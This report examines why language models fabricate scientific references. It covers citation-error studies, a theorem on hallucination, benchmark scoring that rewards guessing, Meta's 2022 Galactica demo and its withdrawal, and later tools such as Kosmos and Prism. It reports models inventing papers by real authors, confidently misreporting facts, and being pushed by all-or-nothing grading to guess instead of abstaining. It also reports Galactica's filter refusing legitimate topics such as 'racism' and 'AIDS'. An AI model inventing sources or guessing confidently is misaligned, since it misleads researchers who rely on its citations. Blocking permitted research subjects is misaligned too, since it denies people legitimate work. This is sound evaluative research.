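# Release norms for scientific language models after fabricated-citation failures

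## What a fabricated reference is and how language models produce one

A reference is the entry in a scientific paper that identifies another work. It usually gives the authors, title, year and journal, and often a volume, page numbers and an identifying code. Scientists cite other work to support claims they do not prove themselves and to credit those who made a finding first, and the reference lets readers check the source. Language models learn from very large bodies of text to predict how a passage continues. They write references fluently, but some of the works they list do not exist. An early public case was Galactica, a model Meta built for scientific work. Meta withdrew its public demo within three days of launching it in 2022.

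A reader can trace a reference by searching for its title in an index such as Google Scholar. Many works also have a DOI (digital object identifier), a code that the publisher registers. A central lookup service takes the reader from the DOI to the publisher's page for the work. In medicine and biology, the reader can instead use a PubMed identifier, the work's record number in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database. Because a DOI either leads to the right paper or does not, as Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) put it in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, and the other searches are similarly simple, references are easier to check than most of what a model writes.

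### Three kinds of citation error

A *fabricated reference* is an entry for a work that does not exist. For *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique. The model listed a nonexistent paper, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", and attributed it to Chitturi and three co-authors.

An *erroneous reference* cites a real work but gets some details wrong. For example, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025), a longer version of the same study, reports that GPT-4.1 dated a well-known 2020 conference paper to 2023 and placed it in a journal.

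An *unsupported citation* names a real work that does not support the claim, even if every detail of the reference is correct. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the example of a sentence that says 50% of participants reported side effects when the cited source says 30%. They sort such errors into nine types, including reversing a finding, stretching a result about Twitter to cover all social media, and citing a paper that contains nothing relevant to the claim. Human authors made these errors long before language models existed. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 review by Jergas of studies of the medical literature, which put the total error rate at 25.4%, with roughly half of the errors major.

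The difference matters because each error takes a different amount of work to catch. A title search should expose a fabricated reference in a minute. An erroneous reference leads to a real paper, so the reader has to compare its fields with the paper's actual details. Someone has to open the paper and read it to catch an unsupported citation.

Some entries sit on the border. GPT-4.1 also gave Niimi a paper called "Self-Supervised Learning: Generative or Contrastive", which is a real title, with five authors, none of whom wrote it, and the wrong year and journal. By the definitions above this is an erroneous reference, since the title still leads a reader to one real work. Researchers do not all count it the same way:

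- Niimi scored it as partly wrong, because the title exists.
- Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, count only references whose titles do not exist, so this one would escape their count.
- *CiteAudit* (2026), a test set for citation checkers, includes real titles with wholly invented author lists among its hallucinated citations.
- *CiteCheck* (2026), a checking tool, grades by severity, with one class for exact matches, another for minor corruption of the details and a third for major fabrication.

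A model can also attribute a nonexistent title to real co-authors. GPT-4.1 credited Ian Goodfellow and several of his real co-authors with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". Goodfellow's group wrote two famous papers with nearly that title, but neither has the part after the colon. Niimi also scored this reference as partly wrong, but under a strict title check it would count as fabricated. A fabrication rate therefore means little unless the reader knows the matching rule and whether the rate is a share of references or of papers.

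An *unmatched reference* is one that a checking system cannot find in its databases, but it is not necessarily fabricated. Zhao and colleagues checked many unmatched references by hand and found that false alarms usually occurred because the cited item was not an academic work or because the software had garbled the title while extracting it. Unmatched references existed before language models did, so a careful count of fabricated references has to subtract that baseline.

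### How a model writes a reference from memory

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train it by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next in a stretch of existing text. To generate text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A model *answering from memory* produces references this way, using only its weights and no search.

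The invented marketing paper shows what can happen. The requested format put the authors first, so the model had to begin with a surname, and "Chitturi" is a plausible one for marketing. That made "Raghunathan" likely to come next, because Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan published together in a marketing journal in 2007, though the model got both sets of initials wrong. Two more names and a year followed. The title then opens with "RFM and CLV: Using", as does the title of a real 2005 paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee. (RFM is a way of ranking customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy, and CLV stands for customer lifetime value.) The model continued with "customer data", a much more ordinary phrase than the real title's "iso-value curves". The journal is real and publishes this sort of article. The volume and page numbers have the right form but don't correspond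 to any article.

Nobody has traced the computation inside GPT-4.1 for this reference, so this account is a reconstruction from the output and the real works it resembles. It explains why the reference looks convincing, because each part is likely given the parts before it, but no step checks whether the whole combination exists. The model can always produce a next token, so it has no built-in equivalent of the empty result a library catalogue returns for a missing book.

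The same procedure gives a correct reference when one continuation is much more probable than the rest at every step, which happens when the training text contains the same entry many times. Niimi tested this by asking GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty computer-science topics and checking all 100 references in Google Scholar. Fifteen were fully right, 68 described a real paper with some wrong details, and 17 were fabricated. For the real papers, the closeness of the model's entry to the true one had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the paper's citation count. Accuracy began to climb steeply at around 90 citations, and the near-perfect copies were mostly for papers with more than roughly 1,200.

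The model got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than the other parts of a reference. It got co-authors and journal names mostly wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, and its accuracy on the year showed no relation to citation count. Niimi's explanation is that people mention titles and first authors all over the web, whereas co-author lists and page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists. For the year, the model seems to supply a date that suits the topic.

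The general pattern is more secure than the exact thresholds. The upper threshold is the citation count of the least-cited paper in the near-perfect cluster, and several of the errors Niimi prints concern papers well above it. The blended Goodfellow entry, for example, corresponds to a paper with 19,612 citations. The model merged two papers by the same lead author and several surveys with almost the same title, so the cause seems to be too many similar records rather than too few copies of one. The study also covers only one model and one field, and it uses citations as a proxy for how often an entry appeared in the training text, which nobody outside OpenAI can count.

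### The argument from facts seen only once

The most developed theoretical answer to whether this kind of error is avoidable comes from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) and a later generalisation, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Both concern *base models*, meaning models after the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text, and before developers shape them into assistants.

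The argument starts from a statistical method, devised by Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953, that uses the items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. Suppose someone draws 1,000 statements about people's birthdays from some large source, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once in the sample. Turing's estimate is that the same share of further draws, about 20%, would concern people who are not in the sample.

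If a model trained on the sample imitates the source well, about a fifth of its birthday statements should concern people whose birthdays are not in the sample. No rule connects a name to a birthday, so the model can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Its error rate on birthdays should then be about 20%, even if every statement in the training text was true.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise for questions and answers. Let *s* be the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with a real answer. Let *N* be the number of training examples and *E* the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows. With probability at least 99%,

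error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. Take 100 million birthday examples with a singleton rate of 20%. The second term is 2/364, about half a percentage point, and the third is about one and a half points. A perfectly calibrated model (*δ* = 0) must then get at least 18% of its birthday answers wrong. With only 1,000 examples the third term is larger than 1 and the formula guarantees nothing, so the small example above is good only for intuition. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about the singleton rate, so for large *N* the bound is close to the best possible.

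Kalai and colleagues base their proof on an easier task, telling true statements from false ones. They take a list that is half true statements and half random falsehoods, and label a statement true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They show that the model's error rate when it generates statements is at least about twice the error rate of this labelling, less some small corrections. For birthdays absent from the training text, the labelling can do no better than a coin toss, so it is wrong half the time and the model's own statements about those birthdays are nearly always wrong.

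Several conditions have to hold:

- The facts must be arbitrary, so that no pattern in the training text reveals the ones that are missing. Arithmetic does not qualify.
- There must be far more plausible falsehoods than truths. References meet this easily, since one can combine names and titles almost without limit.
- In Kalai and Vempala's version, no unseen fact may be much more likely than the others.
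- The model must be *calibrated*, which means roughly that its probabilities match real frequencies, as a weather forecaster's do if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard training objective pushes base models towards this, because a model that is systematically over- or underconfident could lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities.

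Kalai and Vempala argue that language models do not have to invent references. Papers tend to appear many times in training text, since even one that nobody cites is usually listed on its authors' CVs, on institutional pages and in several indexes. The singleton rate for titles should therefore be low, and there is "no inherent statistical necessity to hallucinate reference titles". They suggest limited capacity as a possible cause, because the same weights have to store many other things. If they are right, better engineering can reduce fabricated references, and developers cannot use the theorem to excuse them.

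I would not stretch that reassurance to every field of an entry. — 

Page numbers and DOIs appear in far fewer places than titles do, and for a rarely cited paper they may come close to the birthday case. The theorem also assumes one correct answer per question, which fits "what is the DOI of this paper?" better than "suggest five papers on this topic", where a model could avoid fabricating references by naming only famous papers.

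Later work treats the formula as a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tried to fit exact coefficients and found that they varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. *Innovation* (2026) shows that one version of the original bound becomes uninformative once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports fabrication rates ranging from 11.4% to 56.8% of references across the ten models it audited.

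### Why tests reward guessing

The public mostly uses models that have been trained further after the base stage. Developers could use this further training to teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a model has a 10% chance of getting a DOI right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so a model that always guesses will rank above one with the same knowledge that abstains when unsure. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below an answer that contains errors.

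Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a target of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and the 10% guess now loses 0.8 points on average. At 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds the target.

The arithmetic is correct, but it is less clear how much of the fabrication in today's products comes from this incentive. The paper's argument is based on incentives, and it does not include an experiment that trains a model under the new scoring to see what changes. Niimi's experiment illustrates the pressure on a small scale. The prompt let GPT-4.1 leave single fields blank, but it required five papers and prohibited any explanation, so the model had no good way to indicate that it could recall only three.

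### What abstention, retrieval and the form of release change

A model that can *abstain*, or decline to answer, need not make errors about rare facts. Kalai and colleagues stress that errors are inevitable only for base models. A program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never makes anything up, but it is not very useful. The practical difficulty is abstaining on the right questions.

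Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku can produce a false answer. The model declines to answer by default. When a question concerns something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, internal features for known entities suppress that default and the model answers. Sometimes these features fire for a name that the model has seen but has no further information about, and it then produces a plausible falsehood. When Anthropic's researchers deliberately switched on the "known answer" features, the model answered that the unknown Michael Batkin plays chess. The same error seems likely when a question concerns a researcher whose name is familiar but whose papers are little read.

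*Retrieval* means fetching documents from a search index and giving them to the model before it answers. The model can then copy a title and a DOI from those documents instead of reconstructing them from its weights. Kalai and Vempala note that this can help even if the index holds nothing beyond the training data, which makes sense if the problem is the model's limited capacity.

Web search does not fully solve the problem. When a search finds nothing useful, all-or-nothing grading still rewards a guess. A model with search switched on may also keep relying on memory. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three models that could search the web and found accuracy 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. A model can also retrieve a real paper and cite it correctly but misreport the paper's findings, so retrieval does little to prevent unsupported citations.

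The form of release determines how much of this protection reaches the public. A *demo* is a public page where people can try a model that runs on the developer's computers, and the developer can switch it off. A *staged release* gives access to successively larger groups, with testing between the steps. A *system card* is the developer's report, at release, on a model's tests, limits and safeguards. *Open weights* are model parameters that anyone may download and that the developer cannot recall. People who download them can run the model without a search index, and if they do, test results for the version with retrieval no longer apply.

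## Meta's release and withdrawal of Galactica in 2022

Galactica was a family of language models that Meta trained on scientific text and released on 15 November 2022. Its developers worked at Papers with Code, a Meta-owned website that links machine-learning papers to their software. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) presented the model as an answer to information overload. The preprint server arXiv was receiving 516 papers a day in May 2022, and search engines only return documents that scientists still have to read. The team wanted a model that stored the literature in its weights and could write a literature review, an encyclopedia article or lecture notes on request.

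The five models ranged from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. The training text came to 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from 48 million scientific papers, though about 40 million of those papers were included only as abstracts. The rest was mostly computer code, encyclopedias, textbooks and databases of chemicals and proteins.

Most large models of the time learned from web pages with little filtering. Taylor and colleagues chose a smaller, cleaner collection for Galactica, and for part of it they excluded papers from journals with few citations. The cleaner text did not make the model truthful. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether a model avoids false answers, the 120-billion-parameter model scored 26%, a little above Meta's earlier OPT (21%) but still low. In *GALACTICA 120 B*, a model card (a short document on a model's uses and limits) still available on the model-sharing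 site Hugging Face, the developers wrote that Galactica is "often prone to hallucination", especially on less-cited topics, and that a high-quality academic corpus does not prevent this.

### How Galactica writes a citation

Before training, the team converted the citations in its papers to a single format, with the cited work's title and first author's surname between two special tokens that marked the start and end of the reference. A sentence about long short-term memory, a type of neural network, would contain "Long Short-Term Memory, Hochreiter" between these tokens.

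To get a suggested reference, a user writes a sentence up to the point where the reference belongs and adds the opening token. The model then writes a title and a surname from memory. The special tokens signal that a reference should come next, but they do not ensure that the reference exists.

Taylor and colleagues discuss retrieval as an alternative, and they acknowledge that a model's weights can blend separate pieces of information. But they chose to test how far a model could get using only its weights.

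### The citation test

The developers tested citation on three sets of examples:

- 644 machine-learning methods and datasets, each with the paper that introduced it
- 110 concepts from other sciences, such as the Breit–Wigner distribution in physics, also with the paper that introduced each one
- 1,869 passages from papers held out of training, each cut off just before a citation

Meta's researchers compared Galactica with two kinds of search. The keyword search looked for matching words in an index of titles, abstracts and snippets of the text around earlier citations. The vector search turned each passage and each paper into a list of numbers and picked the paper whose numbers were closest to the passage's. The team tested the vector search before and after tuning it on 10 million examples of passages paired with the papers they cited.

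| System | Machine-learning concepts | Other scientific concepts | Passages from papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 125 million parameters | 7.0% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Galactica, 1.3 billion | 18.5% | 45.5% | 15.9% |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion | 32.0% | 60.0% | 23.0% |
| Galactica, 30 billion | 44.7% | 66.4% | 31.5% |
| Galactica, 120 billion | 51.9% | 69.1% | 36.6% |
| Keyword search | 30.9% | 17.3% | 5.3% |
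| Vector search, untuned | 16.4% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Vector search, tuned | 27.6% | 11.8% | 8.2% |

Galactica models with 6.7 billion or more parameters beat every search method on all three sets. Taylor and colleagues took this as a sign that language models could replace systems that store and search the literature.

Of the three test sets, the passages are the closest to what a scientist needs while writing, and the largest model named the cited paper in about one in three of them. The machine-learning set was probably easier because the training text included more than 13,000 pages from Papers with Code, the site that supplied the questions. The scoring put the model at a disadvantage in one way, because it counted a different but suitable paper as wrong. It also put the search methods at a disadvantage if, as seems likely, only the top result counted, because people who search usually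 look through a list.

The bigger problem is that the score does not distinguish wrong answers that cite real papers from those that cite invented ones. Unlike a search index, Galactica could give either kind. The largest model was wrong in 48.1%, 30.9% and 63.4% of cases on the three sets, but these scores alone do not show how many of those errors, if any, were fabricated references.

### The fabrication figures in the appendix

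The paper does contain some figures on fabrication, though not for the largest model. In an appendix, Taylor and colleagues report an experiment on how to identify papers in the training text. They trained one model of 6.7 billion parameters on titles and another of the same size on alphanumeric codes, with one code for each paper. Then they gave both models the names of machine-learning methods and asked for the right citation. They sorted the answers into correct, hallucinated and incorrect, and grouped them by how often the data cited the right paper. These are some of the groups:

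| Citations of the right paper | Titles: correct | Titles: hallucinated | Titles: incorrect | Codes: correct | Codes: hallucinated | Codes: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 54.5% | 31.7% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 94.7% |
| 2–4 | 30.4% | 38.6% | 31.1% | 9.3% | 4.0% | 86.7% |
| 10–24 | 43.0% | 15.8% | 41.2% | 38.8% | 3.0% | 58.2% |
| 100–499 | 64.6% | 8.3% | 27.1% | 63.5% | 1.0% | 35.4% |
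| 500 or more | 78.6% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 78.6% | 0.0% | 21.4% |

The appendix does not define "hallucinated". Since "incorrect" is a separate column, it presumably means a title or code that matched no paper in the team's records. On that reading, more than half of the references the title model wrote were fabricated when the right paper had a single citation. The title model did worse on a second test, which used the names of datasets. For papers with one citation, 62.5% of its references were hallucinated and 1.4% were correct. Even for papers with 500 or more citations, 6.1% were hallucinated. Niimi later found the same general pattern in an experiment with GPT-4.1.

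The codes nearly eliminated fabrication in the methods test, but for obscure papers they replaced it with an arguably worse error, a valid code for the wrong paper. The result is probably an unsupported citation, which is harder to catch than an invented title. The team chose titles because they gave more correct answers, though it noted that titles were "more prone to hallucination error at lower scales".

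That remark suggests that the 120-billion-parameter model fabricated citations less often than these figures, but the paper gives no rate for it. Readers also can't average the smaller model's rows into one fabrication rate, because the appendix omits the number of questions in each group. The appendix does show that the developers had measured fabricated citations before the launch and found them common for little-cited papers. They put this result in an appendix about formatting, and the main citation results show only accuracy.

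### The paper's cautions and the launch claims

Taylor and colleagues warned that the largest model's citations still favoured popular papers, and that the model would probably need additions before anyone used it "in a production environment", meaning in a real product. They called for software to verify language models' output, which they considered critical for production use. They also expected retrieval to remain useful for fine-grained knowledge.

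None of the three warnings says plainly that the model invents papers. The citation warning is about popularity, so a reader could take it to mean that Galactica recommends too many famous works, all of them real. Elsewhere the paper is much bolder, predicting that models like Galactica will be the next way people access scientific knowledge. It also mentions that Galactica helped write the paper, partly by recommending missing citations.

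The appendix also reprints sample documents generated by Galactica, including the start of a survey of self-supervised learning that cites "Caruana, 2017" for multi-task learning. Rich Caruana's well-known paper on that subject appeared in 1997, so the reference looks like an error in a sample that the developers picked to show what the model could do.

Meta's publicity left out most of the caution. Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) reported that Meta called the model "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe" on the demo's website. The News' *Critics reject Meta-trained AI made to make scientific research easier* quoted Meta's claim, also on the site, that training on more than 360 million citations in context enabled Galactica to suggest citations and help visitors find related papers.

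MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta's latest large language model survived only three days online* (2022) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted on launch day that a user could type in some text and Galactica would generate a paper with relevant references and formulas. The developers had written that a verification layer was critical for products, but no one has described the demo as having one for the references LeCun advertised.

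### From launch to withdrawal

Meta opened the demo on Tuesday 15 November. Visitors could type a prompt and receive a literature review, a wiki article, lecture notes or an answer to a question. MIT Technology Review reported that within hours scientists were sharing biased and incorrect results on social media.

Meta took the demo down early on Thursday 17 November, according to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*. Most accounts say that it lasted three days, while Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense* says two. Both counts are fair because the demo ran for roughly 48 hours spread over three dates. Papers with Code thanked people on Twitter for their feedback and said, without giving a reason, that it had "paused the demo for now".

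The examples that users posted were of several kinds, and only some of them were citation errors:

- *Invented works.* Galactica credited real scientists with papers and software repositories that did not exist. These were fabricated references in the strict sense.
- *Wrong facts.* It got dates and the names of animals wrong, among other things, and a reader had to know the subject well to notice.
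- *Nonsense on request.* One user had it write a wiki entry about a fictional research paper called "The benefits of eating crushed glass". Others got articles on the history of bears in space.
- *Refusals.* Searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, as the computer scientist Willie Agnew pointed out. MIT Technology Review reported a message saying that the query had failed the site's content filters.

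The refusals show that Meta had put at least one safeguard on the model, a topic filter. It blocked legitimate research subjects but let invented papers through.

No report from that week gives a fabrication rate for the demo. People posted their most striking results, and nobody outside Meta had a record of all the queries. The posts show that the demo invented references in ordinary use, but not how often.

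### What the critics argued

Reporters quoted Michael Black, director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, more than any other critic. Black asked Galactica about subjects he knew and found that in every case it was "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". He thought this was dangerous and warned of "an era of deep scientific fakes", because readers would struggle to tell real science from text that is written like science but has no research behind it.

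Black tested only a handful of queries that he chose himself, so "every case" does not amount to an error rate. His argument depends instead on whether readers notice the errors, and most users of a research tool ask about things they don't already know. Anyone can tell that bears in space are made up, but an invented paper by a real author in the right field is much harder to doubt, and Galactica's method of writing citations was well suited to inventing such papers. Two days of a demo could neither confirm nor refute the prediction about an era of fakes.

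Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, objected mainly to how Meta presented the model. In a post collected by The Algorithmic Bridge's *Galactica*, he complained that Galactica pretended to be a portal to knowledge but was really "a random bullshit generator". He told CNET, whose report World Culture Pictorial reposted, that the demo was like a party game in which autocomplete finishes your sentence. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech suggested that Meta should not have named the model after the Encyclopedia Galactica, a store of all knowledge in science fiction, unless people could trust the model as a source.

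Autocomplete is harmless when people know they are using it, but Meta had told Galactica's users that they were getting relevant references. This objection would still hold if the model had been somewhat more accurate.

Omar Sanseviero, who worked at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, made the most practical criticisms. In a Twitter thread (osanseviero, 2022), he praised Meta for releasing the weights and offering a demo, because a demo lets many different people find a model's faults. But he thought the announcement mixed up a research result with a finished product. He also thought the model card was hard to find, the disclaimers should have been clearer, and the generated pages looked too much like real papers. Users had no way to flag a false result on the site, so they complained on Twitter.

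Each of these faults was fixable without retraining the model. The fixes would have made the fabricated references easier to recognise and report, but no less common.

### The defence

After the demo closed, LeCun blamed its users, tweeting, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" He also shared a post that accused Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, of getting a useful demo removed by abusing it. In reply, *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022), a post on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, pointed out that Meta, not Marcus, had decided to remove the demo, and that Meta could have left it up despite the criticism.

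LeCun had a point about some of the examples. Getting the tool to write an article on eating crushed glass shows little about how well it serves a chemist. The Next Web's *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean* answered that people who spread misinformation don't announce how they made it, so it matters that a tool will produce convincing nonsense for anyone who asks. That is a reason to worry about deliberate abuse. The invented references are a simpler problem for LeCun's defence, because people who asked a scientific writing tool for references were using it as he had told them to.

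Other defenders were more measured. Miles Cranmer, an astrophysicist at Princeton, welcomed the project but advised people never to trust its output or use it verbatim, and to treat it like an advanced search of incomplete secondary sources. *Generating research papers reveals our cliches*, a post on the blog jill/txt, describes trying Galactica on a project about machine vision and getting text unlike what an experienced researcher would write. The blogger agreed that the invented facts and references were dangerous but still saw promise in the tool.

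Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, took a position between the two camps. In *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*, he supported the researchers and called their technical work impressive. But he saw a risk of large-scale fakery as well as exciting uses, and nobody yet had a sound method for weighing the two. He would have preferred Meta to assess the model more thoroughly before releasing the demo. The appendix supports this criticism, since the team already had a way of counting hallucinated citations and could have run it on the largest model before opening the site.

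### What Meta withdrew and what stayed public

Meta withdrew only the demo. When it announced the pause, Papers with Code said the models remained available to researchers who wanted to study them or reproduce the results. Days later, The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* noted that anyone could still use the code.

Hugging Face still offers the weights for the 120-billion-parameter version of Galactica under a licence that forbids commercial use, and the model's page shows 701 downloads in one month. Taylor and colleagues had limited the largest model to a size that a single server with Nvidia A100 chips could run, so that other groups could use it.

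The withdrawal removed the easiest way to use Galactica, along with its disclaimers and topic filter. The downloadable model has the same tendency to invent references, and the only warning is in the model card. The sample code on that page begins with a prompt for a citation from memory, consisting of the words "The Transformer architecture" followed by the token that opens a reference.

Even so, the withdrawal reduced the number of people who would encounter a fabricated reference without knowing what kind of system had written it. Most of the students and scientists who could have used a web page could not run a model of this size themselves, because doing so takes expensive hardware and some programming skill. The withdrawal could not stop a determined person from generating fake papers, which was the danger Black had in mind.

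### The comparison with ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, 13 days after Meta closed the demo. According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica, the doomed model* (2023), ChatGPT also gave confident answers that were sometimes false. OpenAI kept it online, and it reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Some people at Meta have taken the contrast as a sign that Galactica was judged unusually harshly for a common fault.

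The contrast shows that inventing things was not enough to force a company to withdraw a model. It does not establish which of the two systems invented more references. No account from the time reports giving both systems the same requests and counting the results, and the number of people who use a product does not measure its accuracy.

The two models were also trained differently, which could explain how they were received. OpenAI trained ChatGPT further by having people rank its answers and using an algorithm to reward the model for answers like the best ones. *Language models grew more reliable and less biased in 2022*, a year-end review, describes this as an effort to reduce untruthful, biased and harmful output. Meta put Galactica online as a base model. The team had mixed some example questions and answers into its training text but left the usual second stage of training for later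 work.

Meta and OpenAI also made different promises about their products. Both gave warnings, so disclaimers alone don't distinguish the two cases. Meta put warnings on its demo, and OpenAI stated in its announcement that ChatGPT could write plausible but incorrect answers and that this was difficult to fix. But ChatGPT was a general chatbot, which people could enjoy using for a poem or a recipe without caring whether it was reliable on scientific literature. Meta promoted Galactica as a source of scientific knowledge with references, so a fabricated reference was a failure at the job Meta had advertised.

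Meta's reputation may also have played a part. In August 2022 the company had released BlenderBot, a chatbot that soon made offensive and untrue statements, which Vice mentioned in its report on Galactica. With only two launches to compare, nobody can say how much each of these differences mattered. The promise of references is the explanation that best fits the complaints, since critics repeatedly pointed to the difference between a source of knowledge and a text generator.

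### Meta's later account

A year later, two people who had worked on or overseen the release explained what they thought had gone wrong. Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, wrote a candid account, which this report cites only as quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2023).

A team of eight, about a tenth the size of comparable teams, built Galactica and was overstretched by launch. Taylor said that they "lost situational awareness" and released a demo of a base model without checks. They expected criticism and assumed that four disclaimers about hallucination would let people take the model's faults into account when judging it. They also hoped to learn what scientists would ask a language model, which would have helped with later training.

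Taylor added that journalists had queried the model outside its domain, though he conceded that the team should have known better. His objection, like LeCun's complaint, applies to the outputs about bears and crushed glass but not to the invented papers, since citing the scientific literature was clearly within Galactica's domain.

Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president of AI research, gave VentureBeat a different explanation. She said that Galactica was "absolutely a research project", that Meta had given it a low-key release, and that the public had suddenly expected a product that would write their papers. Her account is hard to reconcile with the launch, when Meta encouraged that expectation. LeCun said on the first day that Galactica would generate a paper with references, and in February 2023 he still described it as a model designed to help scientists write papers.

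Pineau also said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. The TruthfulQA scores slightly support this, but that benchmark does not test references, and the appendix figures on hallucinated citations cover only Galactica. Pineau was more self-critical about the release, saying that Meta had misjudged expectations and had published no guide to responsible use, and that today "we would just manage the release".

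Meta controlled its next release, the general language model Llama, more tightly. When Llama came out on 24 February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get the weights. Asked why, LeCun cited the hostile reaction to Galactica. The form restricted who could have the model but did not address how often it invented references. Within about a week, someone had posted a download link for the weights on the message board 4chan.

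## Later launches of scientific AI tools and the criticism they met

Galactica generated its references from memory. Most later scientific tools can search the literature, and several also analyse data or write whole papers. Four launches between 2024 and 2026 show how developers handled references once fabricated citations were a well-known problem.

In 2024 the Tokyo start-up Sakana released the AI Scientist, a program that proposes machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes the papers. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines, gave its staff an assistant called Elsa, nearly a month ahead of schedule (Al-Faruque, *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool 'Elsa' ahead of schedule*, 2025). Five months later Rodriques and Hinks announced Kosmos, a system that analyses a scientist's data and reads papers to interpret the results (*Kosmos*, 2025).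 Its developer, Edison Scientific, was spun out of the research organisation FutureHouse. In 2026 OpenAI presented Prism, a free editor for scientific papers with the model GPT-5.2 built in (*Introducing Prism*, 2026).

| Tool | Launch | Who could use it | What the developer said about accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (Sakana) | 2024 | Anyone who could install the code and pay for a language model | "Occasional flaws", and a built-in reviewer of "near-human accuracy" |
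| Elsa (FDA) | 2 June 2025 | FDA staff | A "very successful" pilot |
| Kosmos (Edison Scientific) | 5 November 2025 | Anyone, through a website with free and paid use | 79.4% of 102 statements accurate |
| Prism (OpenAI) | 27 January 2026 | Anyone with a personal ChatGPT account | No figures in the announcement |

None of these entries is a fabrication rate. The Kosmos figure comes closest, but it measures something else.

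### Where the references come from

Kosmos relies on retrieval. The user supplies a research question and a dataset, and the software runs for up to 12 hours in repeated cycles. In each cycle it starts up to ten tasks, some of which write code to analyse the data while others search for papers and read them. The software stores summaries of the results in a shared record, which it uses to choose the next tasks. According to the technical report *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), an average run includes 36 literature tasks and covers about 1,500 full papers.

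Kosmos ends by writing three or four reports. Every statement in them cites either a paper its search found or a notebook, which is a file containing the code and output of an analysis. This design should make fabricated references rare, because each citation is supposed to lead to a document the system has already opened. It offers much less protection against citations to real documents that don't support the statement.

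The AI Scientist also searches for papers at two stages, using Semantic Scholar, a free index. To check whether an idea is new, it runs a query that returns up to ten results with their abstracts, and it can repeat this up to ten times. If it finds no clear match, it labels the idea novel and goes ahead. It searches again while writing the paper, to find works to cite.

Prism puts GPT-5.2 inside an editor for LaTeX, the typesetting system in which many scientists write their papers. OpenAI lists literature search among the features and advertises AI-assisted citations on its product page. Engadget's *OpenAI releases Prism, a Claude Code-like app for scientific research* describes a press demonstration in which an employee had the app find relevant papers and write the bibliography automatically. In the launch announcement, OpenAI does not say whether Prism checks each finished entry against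 an index, which matters because a search function alone does not prevent mistakes in references.

Elsa had the least access to outside sources. FDA staff use it to summarise reports of harm to patients, compare drug labels and write code for internal databases, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2025). It runs in a secure government cloud. Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's head of AI, told a meeting that none of the agency's models were open to the internet, because that would be "a big security risk", according to RAPS, a regulatory affairs society.

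A model closed off in this way can still summarise a document that an employee gives it. But if the employee asks for studies on a drug and the FDA has not loaded a suitable library, the model can only answer from what it learned in training. The agency has good reason to protect the confidential data in drug applications, but it could keep a copy of PubMed's records inside its own network so that the model could look up papers without sending anything out.

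### Edison's test of its own reports

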